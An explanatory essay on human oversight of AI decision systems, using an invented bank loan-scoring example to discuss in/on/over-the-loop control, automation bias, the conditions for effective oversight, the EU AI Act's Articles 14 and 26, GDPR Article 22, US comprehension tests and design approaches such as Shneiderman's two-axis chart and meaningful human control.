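# Human control of AI systems and whether the people in charge can understand them

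## What human control asks of the operator

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people deliberately monitor an AI system, with the power to intervene, in order to reduce harm. It is a common safeguard where a wrong output could deprive someone of a job, medical treatment or liberty, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require it. The practice is older than current AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research on how people supervise automated systems in aviation, nuclear power, factories and autonomous weapons.

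The operator is the person whose job is to supervise the system and to correct or stop it when something goes wrong. (The AI Act uses the word differently, for the firms that develop, supply or use a system.) The debate over human oversight is largely about whether this person can see where the system went wrong and judge what is at stake in accepting or rejecting its output.

In an invented example, a bank's AI system gives each loan application a risk score and recommends that the bank approve or refuse it. A loan officer must confirm or reject the recommendation before the applicant gets an answer. The example is deliberately ordinary, but it involves most of the points people disagree about.

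### In, on and over the loop

This officer is a human in the loop, because no decision takes effect until she approves it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase combines ideas from aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm, from autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts, and from machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model. Writers therefore use it loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) complain that computer scientists apply it both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

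Baum and Laux propose a causal test instead. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her, so she acts as a gate. She is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them, so she acts as a switch. Suppose the bank rewrites its rule so that each recommendation takes effect after ten minutes unless the officer objects. Her screen may look the same, but she has moved from in the loop to on the loop, because doing nothing now lets the decision through. By the same test, a compulsory sign-off keeps her in the loop no matter how little thought she gives it. They state that the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient.

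What the officer sees depends on the arrangement. In the loop, she sees one application at a time: the file, the score, the recommendation and two buttons. On the loop, the system answers applicants directly while she watches a running list, perhaps with alerts for large sums or odd files, and opens only the cases that draw her attention. Over the loop, she sees no individual applications. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines over-the-loop control as setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. The officer, or more likely her manager, decides what default rate the bank will tolerate and then reads monthly figures on approvals, defaults and differences between groups of customers. Baum and Laux classify similar arrangements as types of on-the-loop control. They use "asynchronous" for periodic review that corrects future decisions and "anticipatory" for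 limits that people set beforehand and can revise.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates in-the-loop control as the strongest and the slowest, and notes that it can turn into rubber-stamping when files pile up. On-the-loop control is faster but depends on vigilance, which fades. Over-the-loop control can handle large volumes, but people discover harm to individuals late. It also recommends combining the three according to the stakes. For example, a bank might let the system handle small loans while an officer watches, but require her approval above a certain sum or when the applicant is vulnerable. AI agents plan and carry out many steps by themselves, so people can't approve every action, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that periodic review after the fact will become more common.

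### What the officer has to understand

Whichever arrangement the bank picks, it relies on the officer's comprehension. She has to know what the system did, recognise a logic failure (a fault in how the system got from its inputs to its output), and understand the downsides of each of her choices and who would bear them.

Knowing what the system did includes knowing whether the score is based on the applicant's bank statements or only on a credit record, and which documents the system ignored. However, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, allow that an operator may be unsure or ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as she knows enough to achieve her purpose. They add that the inputs can matter as much as the outputs, which they say is missing from the AI Act's list of what an operator should understand.

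Logic failures are harder to detect because the output often doesn't reveal them. Suppose the system recommends refusing a loan to an applicant whose outgoings already exceed her income. Refusal is the right answer, but the system missed her outgoings and marked her down because of her postcode. An officer who checks only whether the answer is right will not notice the error, and the same logic will then refuse the next applicant from that street, who could have repaid the loan. Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute gave a similar example in the institute's podcast. A system that predicts future offending may assign a person a higher risk because of the neighbourhood they live in, which people may well find unfair to the individual.

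A wrong recommendation can also look sound. For example, a system might recommend approving a man with a clean payment history and an apparently high monthly income, when it has counted a one-off redundancy payment as salary. The summary on the screen is coherent, so an officer who checks only whether the recommendation is plausible will accept it.

According to Gaube and colleagues, an operator can catch something like this only if the relevant cue is available, she notices it, and she interprets it correctly. The officer therefore needs access to the original bank statement, a reason to open it, and the sense to see that a payment which appears once is not a wage. If any of these is missing, she approves a loan that the man cannot repay. The remedy would be a better screen for the first failure, more time per file for the second, and better training for the third.

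The officer also has to weigh the harm each kind of error does. If she approves a loan that goes bad, the bank loses money and the borrower is left with a debt and perhaps a ruined credit record. If she refuses a sound applicant, the applicant loses the house or the van they needed for work, and the bank loses some interest. Defaults show up in the bank's accounts, but wrongful refusals usually don't. Tightening the bank's standards reduces defaults and increases wrongful refusals, and even full knowledge of how the system works would not settle how to balance the two.

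Even with a numerical rule, somebody still has to judge whether a system's output is fair. Laux imagines a hiring tool whose developer counts a selection as fair if the less successful group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the other group's. The tool picks four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which breaks the rule, but a supervisor may consider the two results roughly equal.

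### Four conditions of effective oversight

An officer could understand all of this and still fail to prevent a bad loan. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, hold that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an operator can do this effectively if and only if she has epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, took up the same four conditions.

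Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Operators meet this condition by understanding the system. Without that knowledge, the officer approves the man with the redundancy payment in good faith, unaware of the risk.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose the officer spots the mistake and clicks "reject", but the bank's software logs her click as feedback and sends the approval anyway. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. Their own examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. The officer would also lack causal power if she had only a split second to use an override.

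They use "self-control" to mean that the operator can choose any of the options open to her and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can take this ability away. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was streaming a television show. Laux uses this case to open discussions of oversight. He does not excuse the driver, but he also asks why anyone would design a job that bores the person doing it. The officer can lose self-control in the same way by her three-hundredth file of the day, when she has the statement open but reads it without taking it in.

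An operator has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. Malice is an obvious failure, as when a racist who oversees university admissions overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Role conflicts are subtler. If the bank pays the officer by the number of loans she closes, she has a reason to overlook the redundancy payment. Having to file a report after every override can have a similar effect, because an officer who doubts that she could justify her decision in writing may go along with the system.

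A stop button provides only causal power. The officer can use it to halt the whole lending system, but she learns nothing from it about the misread payment, and she is still as tired and as dependent on her bonus as she was before. Sterz and colleagues' chart of what helps oversight links intervention options to causal power alone. They do say that the AI Act's provisions on overriding and stopping a system also reflect a need for self-control, but this is something a person needs in order to use the button, and installing the button does not provide it.

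The conditions also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants with one. These findings are self-reported, so the first group may not actually have known less.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions (knowledge, power and self-control) together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this view, an officer without them is not to blame for the bad loan, even if the bank disciplines them for it. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" in such cases, where people have the responsibility for preventing harm but not the means.

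Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough. They say they use vague words like "sufficient" and "fitting" because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different amounts. That is reasonable for a definition, but it means that two people can accept all four conditions and still disagree about whether a given loan officer meets them.

### Automation bias

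A common threat to these conditions is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of it, in which people use a machine's answer "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice. For example, a loan officer refuses an applicant because the system recommends it, even though the file shows a reliable borrower. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The officer might miss a forged payslip because no warning appeared and she had stopped looking at payslips. An officer on the loop is especially prone to errors of omission because she may never open a file unless something draws her attention to it.

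Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is most likely with systems that work reliably, and that moving one's attention elsewhere is then rational, so laziness is a poor explanation. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit becomes what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

### Where the positions part

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the underlying difficulty with a hospital example. If a system diagnoses correctly in 90 per cent of cases and doctors in 80 per cent, how often could the doctors tell its right answers from its wrong ones?

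With those same figures, the bank's system would decide 90 of 100 applications correctly and the loan officer would decide 80 correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 26 applications, with the system right on 18 and the officer right on 8. If she overrides the system at every disagreement, the bank gets 80 decisions right, fewer than the 90 it would get without her. If she overrides it only on the 8 where she is right, the bank gets 98. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing file is confusing for everyone and the officer has usually seen the recommendation before she forms a view. Even so, the value of having her there depends on whether she can tell which of the disputed recommendations are wrong.

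Those who defend human oversight in law think that people affected by a decision should have a competent person with real authority between them and the machine. Designers add that engineers and employers can shape the system and the job to make this person's control genuine. Sceptics answer that control without understanding is a false safeguard, an argument that goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, takes this argument furthest for general-purpose AI. It argues that once the system automates the reviewer's own analysis, proper checking takes the time and expertise that the system was supposed to free up. Others would make institutions that approve, test and audit systems mainly responsible for control, rather than the individual officer.

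The disagreement depends on four questions of fact. Do operators notice when the system is wrong, as with the redundancy payment? If not, can explanations, training or help from other machines restore enough understanding for them to notice? Can an officer who sees one file at a time weigh a wrongful refusal against a default, and say who should bear the risk? And will she still be able to judge a loan herself after AI agents have done most of the judging for some years?

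## The legal case for human control

The lawmakers' case for keeping the loan officer starts with the risks that remain after the engineers have finished. A provider (the firm that develops the system) can test it on past applications, correct its training data and document its accuracy for different groups, but some applicants will still be unlike anyone in the tests. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the AI Act's rule on human oversight as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under this rule, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly where these persist despite the Act's other requirements. Those requirements include accuracy, documentation and risk management, so the officer is an extra safeguard and does not excuse a poor system.

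The rest of the case concerns the applicant. If the bank refuses him, he may want to know why, to point out that the system misread his bank statement, and to have the decision reviewed by someone who can change it. If the refusal was unlawful, he also needs someone to hold responsible. *Better Together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, identifies three claims of this kind in the literature: people can reduce bias and error, take responsibility that an AI system cannot legally bear, and bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. The article concludes that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice.

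### Reasons other than accuracy

If the bank's system is more accurate than the officer and accuracy is all that matters, the bank should remove her unless she can spot the system's mistakes. Defenders of human control give other reasons for keeping her, usually autonomy, dignity and the right to contest a decision.

The argument from autonomy is that people should keep the power to decide, even if this leads to some mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that this argument could explain why the Act warns operators against trusting a system too much but not against trusting it too little. A legislature that cared only about correct outcomes would worry about both. The paper offers this explanation as a possible reconstruction of the Act's logic, since the drafting history does not explain the choice.

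The argument from dignity is that an applicant is entitled to have someone consider his own case, whereas scoring treats him as one of a group of people with similar records. The argument from the right to contest a decision is more practical. An applicant can use that right only if someone will hear his objection and has the authority to act on it.

These ideas entered EU policy before the AI Act. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which listed seven requirements, starting with human agency and oversight. The group linked oversight to respect for human autonomy. It also proposed that the less oversight people have over a system, the more testing and stricter governance it needs. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), repeats that rule almost word for word in its guide to Article 14.

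Most of these reasons require the officer to understand the machine, though none requires her to be more accurate than it. If she can tell the applicant only that his score was low, she has not answered him, and rereading the score is not reconsidering his case. The argument from responsibility seems to require less understanding, because a court can hold the bank liable whatever the officer knew. But the bank would be just as liable without her, so its liability is not a reason to have an officer. Blaming her personally is harder to justify if, as Sterz and colleagues hold, a person without sufficient knowledge is not morally responsible for the outcome.

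### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems. These are either products and safety components already regulated under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as education, asylum and credit scoring. The bank's system therefore counts as high-risk. The provider must supply it in a way that gives the people assigned to oversee it five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

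Under point (a), which covers the system as a whole, the officer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that she can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. To do this, she has to know what normal performance looks like. She might well notice if approvals doubled overnight, but the misread redundancy payment is harder to notice because the recommendation looks like any other. A warning from the provider that the system confuses one-off payments with wages would help, but the provider can give that warning only if it has found the problem.

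Point (b) requires the officer to be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. This presumes that she can observe her own habits. She may know that people have this tendency and still not notice it in herself while working on a file.

Under point (c) she must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. A risk score of 70 might mean a 70 per cent chance of default, or that the applicant is riskier than 70 per cent of past borrowers. She has to know which, because the two could lead to different decisions. She could know this and still not know whether the system read the bank statement properly, which is why Sterz and colleagues objected that the list leaves out the inputs.

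Point (d) gives the officer the ability to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This assumes more than any other item on the list, because to use the power well she needs her own view of the application, a reason to prefer it to the system's output, and some idea of how a wrongful refusal compares with a default. Article 14 provides no criterion for deciding when to use the power.

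Point (e) is the ability to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. She has to know when stopping is safer than carrying on. This is fairly easy at the bank, because applications can wait, but stopping an automatic insulin pump could itself harm the patient. The Act's recital 73 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) adds that systems should, as appropriate, include mechanisms that guide and inform the operator's decision "if, when and how to intervene".

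Article 14 does not specify whether the operator must be in the loop or on it, with one exception. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example by matching a face in a crowd, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

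### What the deployer owes

Article 14 binds the provider, which does not deal directly with the loan officer. The provider can build safeguards into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the bank. Article 26(2) requires the bank to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

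The Act does not define these four terms, but they plausibly have different meanings. Competence would include knowing how to judge a loan without the system, since the officer cannot otherwise tell that a recommendation is wrong. Training would have to cover this particular system and its known faults. Authority means that the bank accepts her decision when she overrides a recommendation. It does not require understanding, so a branch manager might have full authority without knowing how the score works. Support would include enough time per file and someone to ask, since without these she may be unable to use what she understands.

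IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that firms often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person could recognise a misread bank statement.

The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. A financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law, but it must still find a competent officer.

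Neither article explicitly requires the officer to understand the system. The provider must make it possible for her to understand it, and the bank must choose and train a suitable person. If she approves the bad loan anyway, the provider and the bank can each argue that they met their obligations.

### When the duties apply, and the weaker literacy rule

These duties do not yet apply. Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amendment moved the Annex III requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the date that now applies to the bank. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the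 new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, so they apply to both provider and deployer duties. The amendment did not change the five abilities, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which copies the consolidated text, shows that the wording of Article 26(2) is also unchanged.

The Omnibus did weaken a related duty, the AI literacy requirement in Article 4, which applies to all AI systems and has been in force since February 2025. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new versions together. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support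 the development of AI literacy among their staff, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

This makes Article 26(2) more important. From December 2027, it will require the bank to give its loan officer the necessary competence and training, whatever the literacy rule allows. Until then, the AI Act does not require her to reach any particular level of understanding.

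### Human review under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

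The officer can therefore take part before the bank decides, so that the decision is not solely automated, or review it afterwards if the applicant objects. A token review would defeat the purpose in either case. Guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 requires meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An officer who routinely applies the score without any real influence on the result does not meet this standard.

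The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain the ruling, the test is whether the final decision, in this case whether to grant a loan, was decisively based on the automated decision before it. A decision can meet this test even when the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a firm could comply with the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The bank's compulsory sign-off may therefore not be enough if the officer simply follows the score.

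Laux and Ruschemeier say it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. As a precaution, its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system operates autonomously and add effective oversight.

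The same paper cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. On its own, that figure is only weak evidence that officers deferred to the system without checking. If the system is usually right, an officer who studies every file and one who studies none may both agree with it 95 per cent of the time. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to look at the cases where the system was wrong, or at how long each officer spent on a file and what they opened.

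### Two American tests of comprehension

Under two American rules, whether a person can understand an output determines whether other legal rules apply.

In September 2025, California's privacy agency finalised regulations on automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as hiring. Technology falls outside this definition if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use its output to make the decision, reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business whose recruiters meet this test avoids the duties that come with such technology, which in many cases include letting people opt out.

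In 2016, Congress excluded some software that gives recommendations to health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. One of the conditions is that the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

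The California test is stricter than the FDA's condition about what the person does, because the recruiter has to carry out an actual review, but it demands less understanding of the system. A recruiter may know that a score of 40 means a weak match without knowing that the system marked the candidate down for a career break. The FDA's condition covers the basis of the recommendation, where a logic failure would be. But it concerns what the software makes possible and how its maker intends people to use it, so a doctor could have the basis on the screen and never read it.

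Both tests also give firms a reason to overstate how much people understand. An employer has fewer duties if it rates its recruiters as competent reviewers, and so does a software maker if it describes its explanations as reviewable. The incentive is weaker in the EU, because the bank must still meet the AI Act's other requirements even if its officer is competent.

### The objection to requiring awareness

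Laux and Ruschemeier object mainly to point (b) of Article 14, which names automation bias. To their knowledge, it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find the choice somewhat arbitrary because people also exhibit others, such as confirmation bias and algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even after seeing that it is more accurate. The reference to automation bias appeared in the Commission's draft of April 2021. Parliament had mentioned experiments on over-reliance in an earlier opinion, but the final recitals do not explain the choice.

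Their deeper complaint is that the duty falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of over-reliance. The provider writes the instructions and designs the screen. But whether the officer over-relies on the system also depends on how tired she is, how many files she has and whether anyone holds her accountable, much of which the bank controls. The Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2), read together with Article 14, plausibly obliges the bank, as deployer, to act as well, at least on the causes it controls.

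Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a notice requirement. The bank's software could display a warning about over-reliance every morning, and the officer could simply close it. A provider might argue that the warning enables awareness and that the officer is responsible for what she does with it. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so measures that fail to make anyone aware should not count.

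Enforcement would be difficult even on Laux and Ruschemeier's reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely shows that bias caused it. Re-running the officer's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the officer was told about the bias and check the time stamps on her decisions. In some cases there is also no agreed right answer to compare her decision with. In the example of the hiring tool and its 80 per cent rule, which Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), the developer and the supervisor may disagree about what is fair.

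But a provider that fears liability for over-reliance may design the system to encourage doubt, and officers may then reject sound recommendations, which would harm the bank and its applicants. A law that aimed at appropriate reliance, meaning that operators accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, would have to address both over-reliance and under-reliance.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS paper, which states that it offers no legal interpretation, lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers too optimistic. Two are about the technology. One is that a system will encounter only the conditions its designers planned for, and the other is that it will hand control to a person when something unusual happens.

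People make ten assumptions about human oversight, seven of which concern how people and systems work together. They assume that automation does not influence human judgement, that a supervised decision is not automated, and that the supervisor has real authority. They also assume that humans and machines do better together, that operators have a workable way to override the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings. The other three assumptions are that operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit the role.

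The paper illustrates each with a case. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, many employees processed the notices without proper review because managers set volume targets.

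How far these cases count against the AI Act is debatable. The Polish advisers lacked the training, authority and support that Article 26(2) requires, so their case could equally be evidence that the rule is needed. The EDPS also chose the cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often oversight fails. The assumption that operators can do the task is more troubling for lawmakers. The EDPS relies on Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that a person can't check in real time a system that was installed because it does the job better. If that is right, training and authority will not make the rule work. Ben Green, who surveyed policies requiring human oversight in 2022, had the same concern.

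### Whether guidance can fill the gaps

Defenders of the law can reply that a regulation covering every sector could not be expected to specify a loan officer's training. EU product law usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes work on such standards for oversight.

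Laux and Ruschemeier accept this route, partly because they thought the Act's text was unlikely to be amended. They propose that the standards refer to current research on how people interact with AI, including all the relevant biases, and that this requirement bind deployers as well as providers. In practice, the requirement might mean a checklist that psychologists have verified, or tests of each oversight arrangement, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would want to prescribe anything so costly for every high-risk system. They also warn that industry interests may capture the standard-setting process.

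AESIA's non-binding guide, in its version of 10 December 2025, shows what such detail could look like. For automation bias, it recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people catch them. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it in a test environment before release and in training. In one example, a system proposes an amount of aid that does not match a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot the mistake, mark it and enter the correct range. The guide also recommends that firms assess staff after training, and that the system record both what it proposed and what the person finally did.

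For high-risk uses, the guide generally recommends a human in the loop who validates each action, even when the volume is high. It advises against having a person step in afterwards, because the effects on someone's rights may be hard to reverse. This is stricter than Article 14, and at a busy bank it could create a queue so long that people stop reading the files.

The forced-error test partly answers Laux and Ruschemeier's problem of proof. A bank that plants fifty bad recommendations learns how many its officers catch, which is much better evidence of awareness than a signed training certificate. But the test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. It would miss a system that correctly refuses an applicant for the wrong reason, such as his postcode, unless the test also examined the officer's reasons. Officers may also be more alert when they know they are being tested.

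Airport security avoids this last difficulty by inserting fictional threats into live X-ray screening at unpredictable moments, a practice the EDPS recommends as a model. AESIA, however, restricts planted errors to test environments because they could lead to real errors in live use. For example, a planted loan recommendation that a reviewer failed to catch would reach a real applicant unless the software intercepted it.

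The guide also sets no pass mark, so a bank could find that its officers miss half the planted errors and still not know whether it may use the system. A harmonised standard could settle this. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, but AESIA listed it as still under development in December 2025.

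## The case that systems can be designed to stay under human control

A standard might one day set a pass mark for the loan officer, but someone would still have to build a system and a job that let her reach it. Many designers think they can, arguing that most failures of supervision are failures of design, because designers and employers decide what the operator sees, what she can change and how long she has to think.

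The Boeing 737 MAX is a good example for people who think systems can be designed to stay under human control. Its automatic flight-control system, MCAS, relied on a single sensor. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) writes that the designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual control. Even an alert pilot cannot supervise a system she has never heard of, so the crashes are little evidence of what a well-informed pilot could have done. Shneiderman argues more generally that what people call human mistakes should count as design failures.

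Designers can explain the bad loan in the same way. The screen showed the officer a monthly income but not the payments behind it, so she had no fair chance to notice that one of them was redundancy pay. The Polish job advisers whose managers discouraged overrides also had badly designed jobs. On this view, operators miss errors because of particular screens, workloads and rules, so it is too early to give up on human control. The argument is convincing where a better design is available, but weaker if operators keep missing the same errors whatever anyone changes.

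### Two scales instead of one

Shneiderman criticizes a list of ten levels of automation that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea machines. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. A bank that gives the officer ten minutes to object, instead of requiring her approval, moves from level 5 to level 6.

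Every step up this list takes some control away from the person. The Society of Automotive Engineers followed the same logic in its six levels for self-driving cars. Shneiderman, who admits repeating the idea in his own writing, now calls the list "mind-limiting" because it leads designers to think they must choose a point between human control and automation, when a good design may provide plenty of both. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

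Shneiderman replaces the line with a chart that has two axes, one for human control and one for automation. These are some of his examples:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Phone camera, lift |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap | Airbag, pacemaker |

People ride bicycles and play the piano partly for the pleasure of mastering a skill, so automation would defeat the purpose. An airbag has to open before anyone could decide whether to open it, so it needs extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use, but no operator. A phone camera sets the aperture and focus and corrects for shaky hands, but the user sees the picture before taking it and can touch the screen to move the focus, for example from a bush to the friend standing behind it. The camera is a real difficulty for the single scale, because it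 does more than an old manual camera and its user has no less say over the picture.

Shneiderman also describes four designs for a device that gives morphine after an operation, one for each of the four boxes. The simplest is a drip that delivers a fixed amount. A more automated machine chooses the dose based on the time of day, the patient's activity and signals from her body, but its sensors do not measure how much pain she feels. Another design gives her a trigger, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes to prevent an overdose. In the version he prefers, she still squeezes the trigger to signal her pain, but machine learning helps to choose a suitable dose, which she could not calculate herself. She can also find out why there are limits, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

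Shneiderman does not want every product to combine high automation with high human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, a 2026 work that restates his chart of the two, likewise recommends the combination "often" rather than always. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) is stricter and treats high autonomy with low human control as a problem in itself. Its example is high-speed automated trading, which could destabilise a market before any trader can react. Shneiderman accepts high automation with low human control for airbags, but warns against the extremes of the chart. His example of too much automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Too much human control can also be dangerous, since it lets a drunk driver start a car, and some cars therefore have a lock that opens only after a breath test.

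### What this would mean at the bank

Under Shneiderman's design rules, an interface should continuously display what matters to the user, let her act in small, quick and reversible steps, respond to each action, show its progress and confirm when it has finished. Similar controls should work in similar ways.

At the bank, this might mean showing the officer the bank statement beside the score, with the system's label on each payment. She sees "salary" next to a payment from a redundancy scheme and corrects the label, and the score falls. She doesn't need to know anything about machine learning to see that the label is wrong. The bank holds the letter until the evening, so she can still change her mind. The system still reads every document, which no officer has time to do, but she has more control than before.

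Shneiderman also notes that finance and medicine often leave time for an alert decision-maker to think, ask a colleague or investigate a recommendation. Besides the on-screen interface, he wants logs that let people reconstruct failures, managers who encourage staff to report problems, and independent bodies that review the system.

But in Shneiderman's most persuasive examples, such as the camera, users know what they want and see immediately whether they have it. The bank's loan officer may wait months to learn of a default, and she usually never learns of a wrongful refusal. Good feedback can confirm that the system has recorded her decision, but not that the decision was right. Shneiderman himself places complex, poorly understood tasks at the frontier of research.

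Another objection, from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), is that the chart leaves out the operator's mental limits. Its vertical axis describes how much control a design offers, which may be more than a tired officer can use. Gaube and colleagues point out that people rely on mental shortcuts and are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. More controls can make things worse, because each extra panel on the screen is another thing to check. An officer who can inspect the label on every payment has to decide which of two hundred to look at.

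Shneiderman knows this literature, and towards the end of his paper he lists vigilance and the loss of skill as difficult open questions. He also says that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Until they have them, a company can place its product in the top right corner of the chart more or less by saying it belongs there. The camera is still enough to refute the single scale, but these problems mean a design that offers a lot of control may leave the operator with little in practice.

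### Meaningful human control

A second approach grew out of a debate among campaigners and governments in the 2010s about weapons that could select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics said that such weapons could not reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, that it was wrong in principle to give a machine control over life and death, and that there might be nobody responsible when one committed what would otherwise be a war crime.

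One response was to require an operator somewhere in the process. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, critics found this too loose because an operator may have little information and time, and the way the system presents information can bias them. Campaigners therefore demanded "meaningful" human control, a phrase that was popular partly because nobody had defined it very precisely. By November 2015, nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

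Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to provide the missing theory. They argue that control requires more than being present, since a person's only job might be to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. Causal influence is also insufficient, because someone can affect the outcome without understanding what the system can do. They add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, so a government that insists on blaming an operator who had none of these may act unfairly and also lose in court.

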